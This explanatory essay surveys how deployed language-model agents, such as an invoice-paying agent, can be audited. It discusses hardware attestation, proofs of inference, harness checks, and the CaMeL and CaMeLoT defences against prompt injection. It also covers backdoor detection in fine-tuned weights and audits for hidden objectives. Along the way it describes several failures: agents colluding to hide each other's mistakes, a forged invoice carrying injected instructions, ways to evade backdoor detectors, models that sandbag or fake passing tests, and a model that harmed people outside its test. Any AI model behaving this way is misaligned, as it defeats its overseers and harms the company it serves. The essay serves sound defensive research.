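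Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With signals based on behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 with signals based on code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

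Cooperation between agents can harm the people they work for. Suppose the company has a second agent check the purchasing agent's payments, and both agents would gain if each kept quiet about the other's mistakes. If each is also tempted to report the other, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "mutual cooperation" means collusion against the company. Levine warns that agents transparent to one another could collude in ways that people can neither match nor detect.

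The exact thresholds mean little for real agents, because they depend on eight hand-picked programs and fixed payoffs. If the outcomes assumed for the unproved pairs are wrong, there is no single threshold, although high transparency still allows full cooperation. The general mechanism is more convincing, since agents can punish a defection only if they can predict it. An overseer should therefore want to read the agents' code without letting the agents read each other's. That is hard to arrange if both agents run on the same model, because each already has a good idea of how the other behaves.

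### When the agent is a neural network

FairBot needs a short text that it can prove things about, and a neural network has no such text. Verifiers can't yet prove much about a language model's output, so FairBot would defect against nearly all language models. Feeding one network's weights into another doesn't solve the problem either. Lin and colleagues point out that the reading network would have to be larger than the one it reads, so two networks couldn't read each other. Very different lists of weights can also produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer of 256 gives more than $10^{506}$ versions of a network that all compute the same thing.

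Two neural network agents could cooperate after checking that they are identical copies, as CliqueBots do. They would need the same instructions and harness as well as the same weights, because a model with the instruction "never ship first" behaves differently from one without it.

A more practical option is to put the promise into the harness, like the limit on payments. A few lines of code could hold the company's money and release it when the carrier confirms delivery, and the supplier would check only those lines. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, work this way. Everyone can read the contract, and the computers that maintain the blockchain all run that same code.

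If the company's program runs on a private server, the supplier has no such assurance. The company could show the supplier an honest program and run a different one, so a proof about the displayed code would not establish what the running program will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the outcomes of pure equilibria (those without random choice between programs) are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

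### Proving which model is running

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits. Changing a single weight in a model's file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same fingerprint. An auditor who has inspected a model can publish its hash, and anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it is the same. Hashing a model with 70 billion parameters, or about 140 gigabytes, takes minutes. But the hash doesn't show which file a remote server has loaded, so a company could send the approved model's hash while running a different model.

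Hardware attestation lets a supplier check which software a company's machine is running. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the machine's chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads, and that software can in turn hash the model's weights. The supplier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The supplier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hashes with those of the audited system. The random number prevents the company from replaying an old report, and encrypted memory is meant to stop it from swapping the model after the check.

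This slows a model only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most typical queries to language models, and almost none for the largest model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters. But the company owns the machine, so it could tamper with the hardware. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a device, built for under 1,000 dollars, that reads the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and a machine's owner could use such a key to forge a report.

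**Cryptographic proofs of inference** require no trust in the company's hardware. The company publishes a fingerprint of the weights and attaches a proof to each output, showing that the model with this fingerprint produced it from the given input. The supplier can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose somebody claims that the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$ is $C$. Instead of multiplying them again, a checker can pick a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

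$$A(Br) = Cr$$

A wrong matrix product $C$ is very unlikely to pass a random check. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 300 million multiplications, instead of the trillion needed to recompute the product. Proof systems for neural networks extend such checks to whole networks and hide the weights. They work with whole numbers, so the proof applies to a rounded version of the model, and the company has to run that version.

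Producing the proof is slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Running such a model once over a text of similar length takes around a second. At that proving speed, a task that calls the model 1,000 times would need about ten days of proving. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model the size of GPT-3 would need more than three hours per call. Such delays might be acceptable for a rare, very large payment, but not for everyday invoices.

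| Method | What the supplier learns | What the supplier has to trust | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are the same | Whoever says that this file is running | Minutes, once |
| Hardware attestation | The machine loaded the audited software and weights | The chip's maker, and that nobody has tampered with the machine | A few percent |
| Proof of inference | This output came from these weights and this input | The cryptography | Roughly a thousandfold |

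An auditor who holds the weights can, with less work, rerun a random sample of logged inputs and compare the outputs. If the company used a different model for 1 percent of its invoices, and this changed the outputs, checking 500 randomly chosen invoices would reveal the switch with over 99 percent probability. The auditor has to allow for small rounding differences between machines, and would discover the switch only after the payments had gone through.

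Each of these methods covers only one model or one output, so none of them shows that the company doesn't have a second, unaudited agent with access to the same bank account. The bank could solve this by refusing any payment order without a valid attestation or proof. The promise would then hold for every payment from the account, whatever else the company runs.

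## What static analysis adds to audits of deployed language-model agents

Proving that the running agent is the approved one helps only if there was good reason to approve it. An auditor can divide a deployed agent into six parts: the model's weights, the harness code, the tools, the permissions that other systems grant the agent, the prompts, and the stored memory. The table shows what the auditor can learn about each part without running the model.

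| Part | What reading it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Which checks every tool call must pass, whatever the model writes | Which calls the model will request |
| Tools | What each tool's code can read, change or send | What remote or disguised code does |
| Permissions | Which accounts, files and addresses the agent can reach | Which of them it will use |
| Prompts | Which instructions the model receives, and where outside text enters | Whether the model follows them |
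| Stored memory | What the agent has saved so far | What it will save next, and how the model will react to it |
| Weights | What changed since an earlier version, sometimes including a trigger word | What the model will do in general |

Tools need particular care because the model chooses among them by reading short descriptions, which may be wrong. A tool described as "checks the balance" could also send the balance to a stranger. *ACaM* (2026) presents a system that uses each tool's code to work out what the tool can do. A language model is used only for what static analysis can't settle, and it can't override anything the analysis has established. The system doesn't cover code that modifies itself after deployment, opaque remote components, or code written to defeat analysis. The analysis in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* has a similar gap, since it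 is sound only for the operations it extracts from a skill and guarantees nothing about commands its parser misses.

Static analysis is fast. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes a tool that traces what can influence an agent's sensitive operations, such as running commands or changing files. It analysed 67 real agent projects, with 37,542 source files, in 51 minutes, or about 45 seconds per project. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for loops in which an agent could repeat a costly action with no effective limit. In the invoice agent, such a loop could keep retrying a payment after the bank's confirmation gets lost.

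### Proving the payment limit

Suppose the invoice agent can reach the bank only through this function:

```
def pay_invoice(supplier, amount):
    if amount > 1000:
        raise LimitExceeded
    bank.pay(supplier, amount)
```

Because the model might request any amount, a static analyser can let `amount` stand for any number and show that only values up to 1,000 pass the check. This proves that the limit holds even for a model trained to steal.

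Small mistakes can still break the proof. In Python, the special value "not a number" is not greater than 1,000, so it passes this check, and an analyser that considers only ordinary numbers would miss the problem. The amount could also be in a currency worth more than the dollar. A safer check accepts only dollar amounts above 0 and up to 1,000.

A comparable proof that the model won't *want* to exceed the limit isn't possible at present, because nobody can write "want" as a specification over a network's inputs and outputs. Verifiers can't even prove the simpler claim that a language model never requests more than 1,000 dollars on any invoice.

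### Plans that a tool can check

The limit doesn't control who receives the money. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions in text that the agent should only read. For example, a forged invoice might contain a notice that the supplier's bank details have changed.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, makes the harness responsible for preventing this. One language model, the privileged one, sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program:

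```
invoice = read_invoice("Acme", "November")
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total?", invoice, number)
account = supplier_records("Acme")
pay(account, amount)
```

A second, quarantined model reads the invoice. It has no tools and can only return a value of the requested type, here a number. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's policies.

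An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a payment to this plan, because the plan already exists when the quarantined model reads the invoice. It also can't change the account, which comes from the company's own records. It can only change the amount, and the harness caps that at 1,000 dollars. The protection is weaker if the plan branches on something in the invoice, such as whether it is marked urgent, because the sender can then choose the branch.

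*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, with comparable task performance. AgentDojo simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL is substantially more secure than defences such as filtering the available tools, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness.

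CaMeL checks its policies while the plan runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the plan before any tool runs. Their system translates the plan into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a system, then tests each policy. One of their policies for payments is

$$\mathbf{AG}\bigl(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\bigr)$$

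**AG** means "at every point on every path". A value is tainted if untrusted data may have influenced it. If a plan violates a policy, the model checker returns the path that violates it, and the privileged model can use that path to repair the plan.

This policy would reject the plan above because the amount comes from the invoice. The company could instead take the amount from its own purchase order, or it could accept tainted amounts up to the limit and require only that the recipient be untainted. Someone who understands the business has to choose between these options.

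The check is feasible because CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, without arbitrary loops. CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on branches and loops and treats every path as possible, so it may reject safe plans. It could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can read a shared file.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

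| Outcome | CaMeL | CaMeLoT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed as intended | 49 | 51 |
| Allowed, but did not do what the user asked | 22 | 22 |
| Blocked | 26 | 24 |

The test contained no attacks, so all the blocked tasks were legitimate requests. Losing about a quarter of the tasks is a lot to give up for security. The authors expect a stronger model to reduce the 22 failures.

Checking the whole plan also makes it possible to enforce rules about the order of actions. In a scenario about a computer security team, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans, such as one that disconnects a computer before anyone has approved it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL's separate checks on each call can't easily express, so the gap was expected. They also had a language model extract the actions each user's request required, and it was exactly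 right on 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks.

### What a harness proof takes for granted

All these proofs depend on the environment being as isolated as the auditor believes. The agent can get around the 1,000-dollar limit if it can open the bank's website in a browser, find another program's password on the same machine, or edit the file that contains the check. The incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model under evaluation harmed people outside the test, shows that isolation can fail even when experts design the environment.

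An auditor can read the agent's permissions to see which accounts and network addresses it can use, and the operating system's settings to see which files it can change. But the operating system, the programming language and the bank's software can all contain bugs, and a proof about the harness assumes they work correctly. CaMeLoT also treats tools as black boxes, so a tool named `supplier_records` that reads account numbers from incoming email would defeat the policy on recipients. Attestation can show that the running code is the code that was audited, but not that the agent has no other route to the bank.

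*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) notes that systems that track data often relax their own guarantees to stay usable, and that a reviewer must examine exactly those relaxations. In the invoice agent, one such relaxation is the exception that allows tainted amounts, so the auditor should examine it.

### What the weights reveal

Weights are hardest to interpret on their own, so most methods compare them with something else. Many companies fine-tune a public model, which means training it further on their own data. An auditor who has both versions can subtract the original weights from the new ones and study the difference. Developers often distribute only this difference, in a compact form called a LoRA adapter.

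One approach is to train a classifier on adapters known to be harmless or backdoored. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, which mostly describe how large the change to the model's weights is and how strongly it concentrates in a single direction. For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the classifier was trained on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, and it correctly classified all 50 new adapters of each kind.

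These results leave the classifier's accuracy in real use uncertain. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2 percent, which would mean 2,000 false alarms on a site with 100,000 adapters. The backdoored test adapters also used the same two triggers as those in the training set, and nobody had designed them to evade the classifier.

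Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find the trigger itself. Let $\Delta W$ be the change in a layer's weights, and let $x_k$ be the numbers that represent token $k$ when it reaches that layer in the original model. Then

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's reaction to that token. On its own this is almost useless, because even two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes the same measurement on several harmless fine-tunes and calculates how many standard deviations the suspect lies above their average. The token with the highest result is the candidate.

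The method runs the trusted original model but never the suspect model. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models counted in the main result, each with about 360 million parameters. A version that only tests whether a model has a backdoor wrongly flagged two of six harmless models, but none after an adjustment for the size of the weight changes.

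An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty on $\sigma$ for the trigger, and the method failed to identify the trigger in any of them, although the backdoors still worked every time.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look for a backdoor's hidden behaviour rather than its trigger. They find the main directions in which the weight changes push the model's internal state, and translate each into a ranked list of words. They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model, using backdoors such as one that makes it bring up whales. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the backdoor was among the first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, as an auditor would not, so this isn't quite a detection rate.

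They also tried to evade each kind of comparison. Reordering the model's neurons, which doesn't affect its behaviour, hid the backdoor from the methods that compare weights. Penalising unusual behaviour on ordinary prompts during training hid it from methods that compare the two models' activations or outputs, but had little effect on the best of the weight-based methods. No single method resisted both attacks, so an auditor should use more than one.

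Another problem is that one of the methods can flag a trigger in a model that has no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The method ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in a backdoored model, because the control had also learned to recognize it.

The methods may also get worse as models grow. Khilar cites Lelle's study of a detector that uses only weights. The detector's AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. TrojAI, a US government research programme, likewise concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

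The proofs that nobody can efficiently find certain backdoors assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites work by Kaneko, who argues that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger by training on poisoned examples, an auditor with the weights can in principle reconstruct that trigger. This would help against someone who can only tamper with the training data, but not against a dishonest developer, who could construct the weights directly.

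Language models can also learn to read weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* cites up to 99 percent accuracy for specially trained models, but only at simulating small transformers. *W2T* (2026), which infers an adapter's abilities from its weights, warns against treating such results as definitive judgements about a model's intent or safety. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original cannot reveal a behaviour that the original already had.

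### Audits that run the model

Running a suspect model makes some backdoors easier to find. Khilar reports that a method by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which looks for text that attracts unusual attention inside the model, found 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm. *Watch the Weights* (2025) combines static analysis with monitoring. It takes directions from the weight difference, then monitors the running model for activations that line up with them, so it can catch a trigger only when someone sends it. By Khilar's account, it flags 56 to 100 percent of triggered prompts and at most 1 percent of harmless ones.

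In the best-known test of a whole audit, held in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward model that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to them failed.

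The teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Behavioural tests and interpretability tools that read activations both run the model. Searching the training data uses neither the running model nor its weights. The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving auditors the training data, but it reveals little about what they can learn from weights alone.

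Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues made this test repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator talked to each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

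With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having another model write many text openings, which the audited model continued outside its usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but did slightly worse than conversation alone on models with stronger training against confessing. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

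None of these tools worked from the weights alone. The 56 models are public and much closer in scale to deployed models than those in the studies above, so researchers could test weight comparison on them.

The AI investigator didn't always make good use of its tools. On models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to write code that fakes passing tests, one tool pointed to features about programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately underperform. Sheshadri and colleagues write that access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify these models.

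### Predicting an agent from its record

Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour may not determine what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out exactly how much an auditor can predict from such a record. They assume that the agent has a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and picks the best action according to that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the environment where the behaviour was recorded, and that the auditor knows the agent's goal.

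In the simplest case, outcomes are either good or bad for the agent, and a condition $z$ that used to vary is now fixed. The auditor wants to rule out action $b$. This is possible if and only if some other action $a$ satisfies

$$P_a(z, \text{good}) + P_b(z, \text{bad}) > 1$$

Here $P_a(z, \text{good})$ is the probability, in the familiar environment, that $z$ holds and the outcome is good when the agent takes action $a$.

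Suppose the company is about to stop reviewing payments. So far, 40 percent of invoices have gone unreviewed. Among those, rejecting an oversized invoice always turned out well for the agent, and approving one always turned out badly. The sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the auditor can't rule out that the agent will start approving oversized invoices. The record doesn't show what the agent believes would have happened on the other 60 percent if nobody had reviewed them. If 60 percent had gone unreviewed instead of 40, the sum would be 1.2, and the auditor could rule it out.

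The result is tight because whenever the condition fails for every alternative, there are two world models that fit the whole record but lead to different choices. If the agent knows only that something about the environment has changed, no record can rule out any action.

Records from several environments, or knowledge of which factors influence which, can narrow the possibilities. Weaker assumptions widen them: in the paper's medical example, allowing the agent's predictions to be slightly wrong lowers the bound on its preference between two treatments from −0.4 to −0.55. Neither bound rules anything out, because that would require a value above zero. The record also rules out nothing if the agent pursues a goal unrelated to the one the auditor has in mind.

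*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some theoretical support for assuming a world model. It argues that any agent that pursues goals flexibly enough must have learned one. Language models may be less consistent than the theory requires, which would make them harder to predict. These limits apply only to predictions made from behaviour. An auditor who could read the world model in the weights would not face them, but nobody can do this yet for a large language model.

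### How audits go out of date

The proof of the 1,000-dollar limit still holds after a model update because it covers anything a model might output. Adding a tool may invalidate it. A web browser, for example, may give the agent a second route to the bank, so the auditor has to check the permissions again. A remote tool can also change while the company's own files stay the same.

A weight comparison applies to only one set of weights, so auditors have to repeat it after any further training. Repeating it can be quick. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a check that takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, but it needs the adapter as a separate file, so it doesn't work once someone has merged the adapter into the model. Behavioural audits take much longer to repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times for every model and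 tool.

An agent's memory changes with every task. *SPA* (2026) points out that stored memory lets a prompt injection work across separate requests. An email that the agent reads on Monday could make it save a note that redirects a payment on Friday. SPA labels stored data with restrictions on its use and carries the labels into later requests, without showing the content to the model that writes the plans. A proof that treats all stored text as untrusted remains valid as the memory grows, whereas an approval based on reading the agent's notes is out of date as soon as the agent writes another.

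Access also limits what an auditor can examine. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compare it with earlier versions. Developers of closed models usually keep the weights private, and customers send requests to the developer's servers. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API (a connection for sending requests to the model) or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights and gives no rights to auditors hired by customers.

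Voluntary agreements have mostly concerned testing. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after release. Testers can use such access to run a model without receiving its weights.

The invoice company's auditor may therefore never see the weights, and may not learn when the developer changes them. The harness, the permissions and most of the tools belong to the company, so the auditor can read those. Reading them is enough to prove that the 1,000-dollar limit holds, but not to predict which invoices below the limit the agent will approve.
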